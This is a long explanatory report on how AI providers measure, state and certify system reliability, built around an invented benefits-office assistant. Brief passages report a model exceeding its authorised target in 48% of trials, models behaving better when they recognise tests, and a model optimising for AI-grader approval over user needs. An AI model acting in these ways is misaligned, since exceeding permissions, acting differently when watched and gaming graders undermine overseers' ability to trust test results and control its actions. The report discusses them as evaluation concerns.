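# Assuring users that an AI system is reliable: performance disclosure, documentation, confidence reporting and certification

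## What it means to assure users that an AI system is reliable

Assurance is evidence that an AI system is as reliable as its provider claims, given to people who cannot inspect the system. The provider is the organisation that builds the system or puts it on the market. The user is the person who decides whether to act on the system's output. Providers can give assurance in four main ways: publishing performance figures, publishing documentation, reporting confidence with each answer, or having a third party certify the system.

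Assurance is meant to help users decide whether to rely on an AI system's answer. Suppose a city benefits office gives its caseworkers an assistant that answers questions about eligibility rules. The provider tested it on 500 questions with known answers, and it got 460 right (92.0%). It got 30 of the 40 questions about disability cases right (75%) and 430 of the other 460 (about 93.5%). Caseworkers alone are right 85% of the time on every kind of question. A disabled client asks whether she can deduct the cost of travelling to a hospital appointment. The assistant's answer is no, and the caseworker must either pass that on or go by their own reading of the rules.

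### The parts of reliability

Reliability is how dependably a system gives correct, consistent results under the conditions in which people use it. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines it as performing intended functions accurately, consistently and robustly. An older and stricter engineering definition is the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) explains that this definition is hard to apply to AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as browsers and databases, because there is no agreement on what counts as a failure, the range of requests is open-ended, and operating conditions keep changing. The paper instead measures consistency, robustness, predictability and safety,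 each separately from average accuracy.

Consistency is whether the system does the same thing when someone asks the same question again. For each task, Rabanser and colleagues take the share of successful runs, p, and compute (2p − 1)². A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. An airline agent that approves the same refund request on three tries out of five scores 0.04. Suppose one version of the benefits assistant always fails on the same 40 questions, while another has a 92% chance of answering any question correctly on each try. Both are 92% accurate, but the first scores 1 for consistency and the second about 0.71. The office could list the questions to keep away from the assistant only if it used the first version.

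Robustness is how well performance holds up when inputs or surroundings change. The measure is accuracy under the changed conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. If the assistant's 460 correct answers fell to 414 when caseworkers reworded the same questions, its robustness would be 0.9.

A system is predictable if people can tell beforehand when it will fail. Rabanser and colleagues test this by asking each agent how confident it is and comparing its reply with the result. Users can also predict failures more crudely, without confidence figures, when errors cluster in a category they can recognise. For example, the benefits assistant is wrong on 25% of disability questions and 6.5% of the rest.

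The Princeton group defines safety narrowly, as how often a system breaks set rules and how much harm results. It deliberately leaves safety out of its overall score because an average would hide a rare disaster. In the 92% figure, telling an eligible family that it does not qualify for food aid counts as one error, the same as misquoting a form number.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks, one of general assistant tasks and one of simulated customer service. They ran each model on each task five times, and also reworded the instructions and introduced faults into the tools. Across 24 months of releases, accuracy rose, but overall reliability improved only slightly, and barely at all on the general assistant tasks. Most models handled tool faults well, but many still had trouble with reworded instructions. The evidence is narrow, with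 only two benchmarks and one software set-up for each, and the newest models tested date from mid-2026. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists the scores for each agent.

Buyers need to ask about more than accuracy, because two imperfect systems with the same score can fail in very different ways. Rabanser and colleagues accept that accuracy would be enough at 100%, where there are no failures left to be inconsistent or unpredictable. A provider who ran 500 questions once has measured accuracy but not consistency or robustness.

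### What the provider knows and the user does not

The provider has 500 graded answers, while the caseworker has only the answers to this week's questions, most of them ungraded. Experience closes this gap slowly. Someone who carefully checked 20 answers from a 92% accurate assistant would have about a 19% chance of finding no mistakes, and would on average have seen fewer than two disability questions.

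One experiment suggests that the gap between an AI system's perceived and actual accuracy may hardly close with use. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, gave 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles 45 hard questions about food-assistance rules. A control group of 31 worked alone. The other 94 saw a chatbot suggestion beside every question, and the researchers set the share of correct suggestions in advance, from 53% for some participants to 100% for others. Afterwards, the caseworkers' estimates of their chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its actual accuracy (0.04). Those with a bad chatbot did not follow it significantly less often than those with a good one. The caseworkers had only 45 questions on which to judge the chatbot, but they were trained and working in their own field.

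Users who cannot judge a system's quality themselves cannot rely on the provider's word alone, because a provider with a poor system has every reason to make the same claim. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows how a market can fail when buyers cannot judge quality. In its model, used cars vary in quality x, spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at x and a buyer values it at 1.5x, so every car would sell if buyers could see x. Since they cannot, they must judge a car by the average quality on offer. At a price p, only owners who value their cars at p or less will sell, so the average quality is p/2, and a buyer values the average car at 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p. That is below the asking price whatever the price is, so nobody buys, and owners of good cars cannot sell them even to people who would pay what they are worth.

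Unlike a buyer of Akerlof's cars, a city can run a trial of an AI system before it signs a contract, but the trial may be of limited help. Fifty questions in the usual mix would include about four on disability. Perhaps one of those four answers would be wrong, but four answers are too few to infer a 25% error rate.

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows that a statement carries information only if it costs the better type less to make. In its example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, and the employer cannot tell them apart. An amount of education y costs the less productive workers y and the more productive ones y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches a threshold and 1 to everyone else. If the threshold is between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers find it worth studying, so the diploma identifies them. If it is below 1, everyone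 studies, and the diploma no longer distinguishes the two groups.

A provider can write "our assistant is 92% accurate" just as easily when it is false as when it is true. But if it promises to pay for each wrong answer, it pays more when its system is less accurate. Over 100 answers, it would make eight payments if the system is 92% accurate and twenty if it is 80% accurate. Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names, licensing and certification among the institutions that counteract uncertainty about quality. Writing about schools, he adds that the certifier must be credible. Signals can also be wasteful. In Spence's model, when workers are split equally between the two types, everyone would be better off if nobody signalled.

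A provider's own word can still have some value. Spence deliberately left out sellers who return to the market often enough to build a reputation for accurate reporting, and a large AI company is such a seller. But reputation gives sellers a reason to be accurate only about claims that customers can eventually check, and the Los Angeles caseworkers could not tell a chatbot that was right half the time from one that was always right.

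### Trust and reliance

Trusting a system is different from relying on it, though people often ask whether users trust a system when they want to know whether users act on it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), an influential review, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable, and treats reliance as a behaviour. In its account, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to action if circumstances allow. A caseworker may trust the assistant but never open it because typing the question takes too long. Another may distrust it but follow it anyway because nine people are waiting.

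*Trust Us*, a conference paper that tries to reconcile the rival definitions of trust, treats a person's intention to rely on a system as the result of weighing their attitude of trust against the risk they perceive. With the same level of trust in the system, a caseworker might accept its answer about office hours but check one that could cause a client to lose her benefits.

Lee and See describe cases of people trusting automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. The remedy in both cases is trust that matches what the system can do. A caseworker who thinks of the assistant as "right about nine times in ten" has the correct overall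 level of trust but lacks functional specificity, Lee and See's term for trust that tracks the separate functions of a system. The caseworker will therefore trust the assistant too much on disability and slightly too little elsewhere.

### When to follow the system

Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is more likely to be right than the alternative, and not otherwise. In the benefits office, the alternative is the caseworker's own judgement, which is right 85% of the time. The assistant is more accurate than that on most questions (93.5%) but less accurate on disability questions (75%). On the 40 disability questions, caseworkers using their own judgement would get 34 right, compared with the assistant's 30.

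| How the caseworker decides | Right out of 500 | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement on everything | 425 | 85.0% |
| The assistant on everything | 460 | 92.0% |
| The assistant, except own judgement on disability | 464 | 92.8% |
| The assistant, except own judgement wherever it is wrong | 494 | 98.8% |

The last row is an upper bound, calculated as if the caseworker can spot every wrong answer and their own judgement is still right 85% of the time on the questions the assistant gets wrong. In practice, the caseworker's errors and the assistant's tend to overlap more than that.

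The 0.8-point difference between the second and third rows comes entirely from knowing the disability figure. If a provider published only the 92%, the caseworker could only choose between always and never following the system. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) cites a proof that a person and an AI system generally cannot do better together than the stronger of the two if overall accuracy alone decides whom to follow. Under the paper's framework, if the two never overturn an answer they agree on, the pair beats the system alone only when the person corrects the system's wrong answers more often than they overturn its right ones. On the 40 disability questions, if errors are independent, the caseworker corrects an average of 8.5 wrong answers and overturns 4.5 right ones, which gives the four extra correct answers.

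Researchers disagree about when reliance on an AI system is appropriate. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, favours a definition that requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. By that standard, someone who always follows an accurate system is merely complying with it. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls this kind of standard outcome-graded and argues against it. Suppose two loan applications are identical and the AI gives the same advice on both, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. The outcome-graded standard makes following the advice appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, though nobody could have told the cases apart. Fok and Weld prefer to grade the person's strategy by whether they went with their own judgement or the AI's, whichever was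 more likely to be right given what they could know.

Fok and Weld's view is better for judging a user's decision, since no one can act on an outcome they have not yet seen. Outcomes still matter for measuring harm. Over-reliance means following wrong output and under-reliance means rejecting right output, and a caseworker who applies the rule perfectly will still do some of both. The rule also treats all mistakes as equally harmful. If wrongly turning a client away does more harm than wrongly encouraging her to apply, the caseworker should want a higher probability that the system is right before passing on a "no".

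The Los Angeles caseworkers sometimes followed wrong suggestions and sometimes rejected correct ones. On easy questions, where most of the control group needed no help, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two-thirds. On hard questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right scored 65%, compared with 22% for the control group, but they would have scored 100% by copying every suggestion. Gosciak and colleagues attribute this shortfall to a lack of trust, and propose giving caseworkers an estimate of the chatbot's overall accuracy, or citations they can check.

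### Four mechanisms

To apply the rule, users need to estimate both the system's probability of being right on the question at hand and their own. Each of the four mechanisms helps with the first estimate. Performance disclosure gives an average, such as the 92%. Documentation sets out intended use, test results and limits in a model card (for a model) or a system card (for a whole deployed system), and is the natural place for the disability figure. A confidence report is a number, phrase or mark attached to one answer, so it is closest to what the caseworker needs when deciding. Certification adds an assessment by an outsider, who has less reason to favor the product. None of the four helps users estimate their own accuracy, and Fok and Weld warn that people who misjudge their accuracy relative to the system's may do worse by following the rule.

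| Mechanism | Who makes the statement | What it is about | When the user sees it | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance disclosure | The provider | The system, averaged over a test | Before buying or first use | Whether the answer on the screen is right |
| Documentation | The provider | A model or a deployed system, with its uses and limits | Before use, if the user opens it | Whether the provider tested well and left nothing out |
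| Confidence report | The provider, through a figure the system generates | A single answer | Together with the answer | Whether answers marked "90% sure" are right 90% of the time |
| Certification | A third party | An organisation's management of its AI work, or one system in one use | Usually before buying, as a certificate or seal | Whether a given answer is right; if it covers only the organisation, how often any system errs |

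## Measuring performance and stating it truthfully

A provider that discloses its system's performance usually publishes one number, such as the benefits assistant's 92%. That number depends on what the provider counted as a mistake, which questions it asked, how many it asked and how it set up the system. To produce a figure users can rely on, the provider has to define a failure, draw test cases from real use, run the test, calculate the uncertainty, break down the result by type of case, state the test conditions and set a date for retesting.

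### Defining a failure

Some answers are neither clearly right nor wrong. The benefits assistant might give the right income limit but leave out an exception, or it might decline to answer. The provider should decide how to count such answers before it sees any results, because afterwards it can pick whichever method gives the better score.

Suppose the assistant declined to answer 20 of the 40 questions it failed. Leaving refusals out of the count raises its accuracy from 92% to 95.8% (460 out of 480). An office deciding whether to buy the assistant needs the 92%, which is how often a caseworker who asks a question gets a right answer. The 95.8% is more useful to a caseworker who already has an answer on the screen. Either figure is honest if the provider explains how it treated refusals.

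The provider should also count serious errors separately, because an assistant that makes 40 serious errors has the same accuracy as one that makes 40 trivial errors on the same test. For the benefits office, a serious error might be any answer that would lead a client to lose, or not to claim, a benefit she is entitled to.

### Drawing the questions and grading the answers

The best source of test questions is a random sample of what caseworkers have asked, for example in a pilot or in emails to a policy helpdesk. Questions that developers invent tend to be tidier, with one issue each and all the relevant facts supplied. The provider also has to keep the test questions away from the people who tune the system, or the score will partly reflect how well they fitted the system to those 500 questions.

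A random sample contains few questions of any rare kind. A provider that wants to know more about disability cases can include extra ones, but it must then weight the results to match the mix in real use. Suppose it tests 200 disability questions and 460 others, and the assistant gets 150 (75%) and 430 (93.5%) right. The raw total is 580 out of 660, or 87.9%. Disability questions make up only 8% of real use, so the figure for the office is 0.08 × 75% + 0.92 × 93.5%, or 92% again.

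Ideally, two people who know the rules grade each answer independently, and the provider reports how often they agreed. Many developers use another AI model as the grader because it is cheaper, but a system can get high grades from an AI model without being useful. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a newsletter review of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, describes the model as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. A provider that uses an AI grader should have people regrade a random sample of the answers it graded.

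The answer key can be wrong too, even in well-known public tests. The research group Epoch AI reviews benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks for comparing models. In a round reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), it graded one benchmark as verified and three as flawed. It could not reach a verdict on four others because too little information about them had been published.

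### Calculating the uncertainty

Another 500 questions from the same office would probably give a slightly different score. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true accuracy in about 95% of such samples. A good method for test scores is the Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927. If p is the share of correct answers, n the number of questions and z = 1.96, the two ends of the interval are:

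(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 460 correct answers out of 500, the Wilson interval is centered on 91.7% and extends 2.4 points to either side. A simpler formula found in many textbooks, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), fails when the score is close to 100%. If a system got all 500 questions right, the simpler formula would give a range of 100% to 100%, implying no uncertainty, while the Wilson interval would run from 99.2% to 100%.

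| Questions | Right | Share right | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 460 of 500 | 92.0% | 89.3% to 94.1% |
| Disability | 30 of 40 | 75.0% | 59.8% to 85.8% |
| All others | 430 of 460 | 93.5% | 90.8% to 95.4% |

The assistant is almost certainly worse on disability questions than on others, since the two intervals are far apart. It is less certain that the assistant is worse on disability than the caseworkers, who are right 85% of the time. That figure lies just inside the interval, so a test of 40 questions can't quite rule out equal accuracy. Caseworkers will probably still do better using their own judgement on disability, but the provider should test more of these questions before advising them to. If the assistant got 150 out of 200 right, the interval would be 68.6% to 80.5%, which excludes 85%.

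Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many questions. To estimate the overall figure to within one percentage point either way, the provider would need roughly 2,800.

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. If the 500 questions came from 100 client files with five questions each, an assistant that got one question about a file wrong would be more likely to get the others wrong too. With a correlation of 0.3 between answers from the same file, the 500 questions would give about as much information as 227 independent ones, and the margin would grow from 2.4 points to about 3.6. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Evan Miller of the AI company Anthropic, 2024) found that allowing for such groups can make the margins on popular benchmarks more than three times as wide.

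A confidence interval doesn't account for a badly chosen test. If the provider took its 500 questions from a training manual, the range of 89.3% to 94.1% would describe the assistant's accuracy on training-manual questions, which may differ from its accuracy on the questions users ask.

### Breaking the result down

An overall score can lead a buyer to the wrong product. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, on which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering alone, Fable scored 167 and Astra 164, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. A company that chose a programming assistant by the overall index would have picked the model that scored lower on software engineering.

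The breakdown should use categories that users can recognise before they see the answer, because only those help them decide when to follow the system. A caseworker can tell that a question is about disability, but could not easily tell whether it needs three or more steps of reasoning, even though that category might better separate right answers from wrong ones.

Providers should decide before the test which categories they will report. If a provider splits its results into 20 independent categories and calculates a 95% confidence interval for each, there is a 64% chance that at least one interval will miss the true value. A provider that searches its results for strengths can nearly always find a category in which its system seems to excel. An apparent weakness found this way may also be due to chance, so the provider should test it again with new questions.

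### When a test finds no failures

A system that passes every trial in a test may still fail sometimes. If its true failure rate is f, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for f gives about 3/n, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. This result is called the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983), using examples such as a treatment that has so far had no serious side effects.

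If the benefits assistant had answered all 500 questions correctly, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.6%. To show that it is right at least 99.9% of the time, the provider would need about 3,000 correct answers in a row. A single mistake would raise the requirement to about 4,700 answers.

OpenAI's launch announcement *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test of whether a model will exceed its permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time when OpenAI ran it without its usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. Zero in 100 trials would be compatible with a true rate of 3%, and zero in 1,000 with 0.3%. Either would be a large improvement on 48%, but a company running the model on thousands of tasks a day would want to know which it was.

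The arithmetic is also valid only if the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. Some models can now recognise tests and may behave better when they do, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour in use.

### From one answer to a whole case

Caseworkers usually need more than one answer to settle a case. Suppose a case depends on eight questions, on subjects such as income, rent, household size and immigration status. If the assistant has a 92% chance of getting each one right and its errors are independent, the chance that all eight are right is 0.92⁸, or 51%, so about half of all cases would contain at least one wrong answer. To get 95% of cases entirely right, the assistant would have to answer 99.4% of questions correctly.

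The 51% figure assumes, for convenience, that errors are independent, and the real figure could be well above or below it. The share of cases free of error would be 92% if all the errors fell in the same few cases, but only 36% if no case had more than one error.

The disability figure gives some idea of how uneven the result might be. Suppose that 8% of cases consist entirely of disability questions and the rest contain none. Then 58% of the other cases would be free of error, but only 10% of the disability cases would be. The overall share would still be 54%, slightly higher than if errors were independent.

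Performance statements should therefore use the unit of work that matters to the user. A provider that sells the assistant for quick questions can report accuracy per question. If it advertises the assistant for preparing whole eligibility decisions, it should test whole decisions, because multiplying per-question accuracy across the questions in a decision gives only a rough estimate of how often the whole decision is right.

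### Stating the test conditions

The software around a model can change its score as much as a new model would. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, tried GPT-6 Astra in two set-ups. The standard one is the same for every company's models, and a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted one uses features OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a best score of 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in the adapted one. In the adapted set-up, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none".

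The same thing happened with the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it scored 100% in the adapted set-up and 70.3% in the standard one. The choice of set-up also affects which model comes first. Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard set-up with 81.2%, but ARC Prize's *Results* table lists it at 97.72%, behind Astra at 100%.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains where such gaps come from. The standard set-up at the time discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work the game out afresh each time. It also dropped the oldest part of the history once the total length passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI recommends comparing models using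 tests with the same settings as its products. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that leaving out provider-specific settings keeps the comparison fair.

OpenAI is right that a test should resemble the product if it is meant to predict the product's performance, but a common set-up is better for comparing models from different companies, as ARC Prize argues. ARC Prize now reports both results and labels each one. The most useful figure for a buyer is the one from the set-up closest to its own. If the city buys a finished product, that is the product's set-up. If its IT department connects the model to a basic chat window that forgets earlier messages, the figure from the common set-up may be the better guide.

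Readers can misinterpret scores when the test set-up isn't stated alongside them. After the launch of GPT-6 Astra, many people compared its 99.9% on the adapted set-up with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard one. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard set-up, which is the figure to compare with Sol's. The technology news site TNW pointed this out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, after making the same mistake in its own launch coverage.

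For the benefits assistant, the conditions to state include the model version, the edition of the rulebook it could search, the language of the questions and the number of attempts at each question. If the assistant's errors were independent from one try to the next, a provider that gave it three tries and counted any success would report 99.9% instead of 92%, but a caseworker who sees only one answer would not benefit from the other two tries.

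### Benchmark scores and real work

A system can lead on benchmarks and still fall short at real work. Epoch AI gave models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and judged the results by the standard it applies to employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the November 2026 round met the standard. Two of the six, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were at the top of Epoch's benchmark index. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders in the previous round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

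This evidence is limited and comes from a single research organisation, and the models might do better or worse in a benefits office. Still, it is enough to show that a top benchmark score does not prove that a system can do a job. Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmark results differ from performance at work. Benchmark designers often set the difficulty by what earlier AI systems could do, with no comparison to people. They also prefer tasks that are easy to grade. Developers sometimes train models for the benchmark, as schools coach students for an entrance exam.

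How strictly a test defines success also makes a large difference to the score. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects, from architectural drawings to video animation. Human evaluators compare each AI deliverable with one made by a paid professional, and count it as a success only if it is at least as good. A deliverable that is mostly right still fails if a client would not accept it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (2026) reports a success rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, the highest so far, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index came out. The same generation of models scored far higher on many ordinary benchmarks.

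### Developers' figures and results in the field

The best-known gap between a developer's figures and results in use involves a hospital model that predates chatbots. Epic, a maker of electronic health records, sold the model to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

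In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on records from the University of Michigan's hospital. The model had an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays, including 2,552 in which the patient developed sepsis. At the alert threshold they studied, it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, though it would have raised alerts for 18% of all stays. Doctors would have had to examine about eight patients with alerts to find one who had sepsis or would develop it.

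Epic objected that hospitals tune the model before they use it. Tuning the threshold would change the number of alerts and missed cases but not the AUC, which does not depend on the threshold. The study's main limitation is that it covers a single hospital system, whose patients and record-keeping may differ from those elsewhere.

A later Michigan study by Kamran and colleagues, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), found that the result depended heavily on when the researchers read the score. The model's AUC was 0.87 when they included scores from the whole hospital stay, but 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The model did little better than chance before doctors had ordered a blood culture, an order that suggests they already suspected an infection. Much of its apparent accuracy may have come from signs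 that the staff had already begun to act. A test that includes those later scores is a poor guide to whether the model can warn doctors of something they don't already suspect.

The benefits assistant could have the same problem. If the provider took its test questions from closed case files, some might contain notes that a supervisor added after settling the matter. The assistant would then score well partly by repeating the supervisor's conclusion, which would not be available when a caseworker asked about a new case.

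Buyers can check a provider's figure with a test of their own. Suppose the city asks the assistant 100 questions from its own files. If the assistant's true accuracy is 92%, it would get 88 or fewer right about one time in ten, so a score of 88 is no reason for alarm. It would get 84 or fewer right less than one time in 100. If the score is that low, the city should ask the provider how the two sets of questions differ.

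### Setting a date for retesting

A performance figure goes out of date when the system, the questions or the correct answers change. A provider may replace the model behind the assistant without changing the product's name. Caseworkers may start to ask harder questions as they get used to it. Income limits usually change every year, so an answer that was correct last year may be wrong this year. The statement should therefore give a date for the next test, and the provider should test sooner if the model or the rules change.

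A provider comparing an old version with a new one should ask both the same questions and report how many answers went from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. Suppose the new version gets 470 out of 500 right, up from 460. If it fixed ten errors and introduced none, the improvement is very unlikely to be luck. If it fixed 30 and introduced 20, two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about one time in five. Caseworkers would also have to deal with 20 new mistakes, on questions where they had learned from experience to follow the assistant.

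A test set becomes a worse measure of performance with repeated use, because developers learn which questions the system fails and fix those failures. The provider can keep some old questions for comparison and use new ones for the published figure. It can also grade a random sample of live answers every month, which would show a decline long before the next full test.

### Who holds providers to their figures

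Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to declare the systems' levels of accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe circumstances that could affect the expected accuracy and, where appropriate, the system's performance for specific groups of people. The Act lists evaluating people's eligibility for public benefits as a high-risk use. If a European benefits office used the assistant for that purpose, the provider might have to disclose how the assistant performs for disabled clients.

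These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The digital omnibus, a package of amendments on which the EU's institutions agreed in 2026, moves the date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Before they sell a system, providers will have to show in a conformity assessment that they meet the requirements. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum percentage. Neither article mentions sample sizes or confidence intervals, so a provider could apparently meet the wording of Article 15 by reporting 92% accuracy without them.

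In the United States, officials have used general laws against deceptive marketing to challenge claims about AI accuracy. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals a system that summarises patients' conditions and treatment. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, a hallucination being a statement that the system made up. In 2024 the Texas attorney general alleged that the company's figures were probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and settled without paying a penalty. Under the settlement, if it advertises such a figure, it must either explain what the figure means and how it was calculated, or have an independent auditor substantiate it. It must also tell customers about known harmful uses of its products.

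The claim was ambitious. By the rule of three, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries without finding one severe hallucination to support a rate below 1 in 100,000. The claim also depends on the meaning of "severe", since a company can lower its rate by narrowing the definition. The settlement addresses both problems by requiring a definition and a method.

In 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, brought a case against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent tests found that the tool was right only 53% of the time on general-purpose text, barely better than guessing. Workado said it had developed the detector on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the model had been trained to classify only academic writing. The FTC's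 order bars Workado from claiming that a detection product is effective unless it has reliable evidence when it makes the claim. The company must also keep that evidence and notify customers.

In both cases, the authorities could test the claims against a definite number. A company that advertises "industry-leading accuracy" gives a regulator much less to check. Enforcement may therefore push cautious providers towards vague language, unless buyers insist on figures or the law requires them, as Articles 13 and 15 will.

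Journalists and researchers do some of the checking that regulators do not. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, *Fortune* compared saved copies of the announcement and found that five figures had changed after publication. TNW reports that Astra's published hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. Some edits favoured a competitor's model. OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points from run to run.

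Noise could explain the change if the test was small, but Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy found that the system card did not give the number of test items. With 500 items, the intervals around 4.2% and 2% would overlap, running from about 2.8% to 6.3% and from 1.1% to 3.6%. With 5,000 items they would be clearly separate, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI offered a more charitable explanation, saying that set-ups and grading are often still changing in the last hours before a launch. He proposed that companies explain what changed whenever they revise a published figure, which every provider could do with little effort.

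A buyer can also write the figure into the contract. Before paying, the city could require the assistant to score at least 90% on a fresh sample of the city's own questions, and to do so again after every change of model. An assistant whose true accuracy is 92% would usually pass a 500-question test. The contract would have to specify who draws the questions and who grades the answers.

### A performance statement for the benefits assistant

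The statement below combines these steps for the invented assistant. It fits on one page, though users may read it and still not act on it.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| System and date | Benefits assistant, version 3.1, tested in October 2026 with the rulebook in force that month. |
| Questions | 500 questions in English, drawn at random from those that caseworkers sent to the policy helpdesk over the previous year. The developers did not see them before the test. |
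| What counts as wrong | Any answer that would lead to a wrong decision, or that leaves out a rule the decision depends on. Refusals to answer count as wrong. Two benefits specialists graded every answer. |
| Overall result | 460 of 500 right: 92% (95% confidence interval 89.3% to 94.1%). |
| Disability questions | 30 of 40 right: 75% (59.8% to 85.8%). |
| All other questions | 430 of 460 right: 93.5% (90.8% to 95.4%). |
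| Comparison | Caseworkers without the assistant are right 85% of the time on both kinds of question. |
| Advice | On disability questions, check the rulebook or ask a specialist before acting on an answer. We will test more of these questions, because 40 are too few for a precise figure. |
| Whole cases | If a case needs eight answers and errors are independent, all eight will be right only about 51% of the time. |
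| Not tested | Questions in other languages, reworded questions, and whether the assistant gives the same answer twice. We asked each question once. |
| Next test | By April 2027, or before release if we change the model, and within two weeks of any change to the eligibility rules. |

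## How users respond to stated accuracy and to warnings

People respond to a published accuracy figure mainly before they have used the system. Once they see some results for themselves, even as few as 20, they give those more weight. Researchers established this with simple classifiers, which predict one of two outcomes. Newer experiments with chatbots suggest that people who never find out which answers were right hardly adjust to the system's accuracy. General warnings that a system makes mistakes seem to have little effect on whether people follow it.

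### Stated accuracy and observed accuracy

In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) asked 1,994 people online to predict the outcomes of 40 real speed dates. For each date, participants read a profile of one dater, including how that person had rated their date, and guessed whether the dater wanted to meet again. They then saw a model's prediction and could change their answer. The researchers told some participants that the model was right in 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of earlier cases, and gave others no figure. Everyone saw the same 40 predictions, so the model's actual accuracy was the same for every group.

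The experiment mainly measured how often people switched to the model's answer after first disagreeing with it. Over the first 20 dates, people told that the model was 90% or 95% accurate generally switched more often than people told 60% or 70%, or given no figure. A figure of 70% had about the same effect as no figure. Stated accuracy accounted for about 6% of the variation in how often people switched. A bonus of ten cents for each right answer made no detectable difference.

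Halfway through, participants saw their own score so far and the model's, which was always 16 out of 20 (80%). Stated accuracy then accounted for only 1.4% of the variation. In a follow-up with 757 people, the model's halfway score was either 55% or 100%. People who had read that the model was 90% accurate still followed it more than those who had read 60% after a score of 100%, but there was no detectable difference after a score of 55%. A third experiment, with 1,042 people, used stated accuracies that were further apart, 50% and 90%, and these still affected how much people followed the model after a score of 55%. The observed score also had an effect, whichever stated accuracy people had read.

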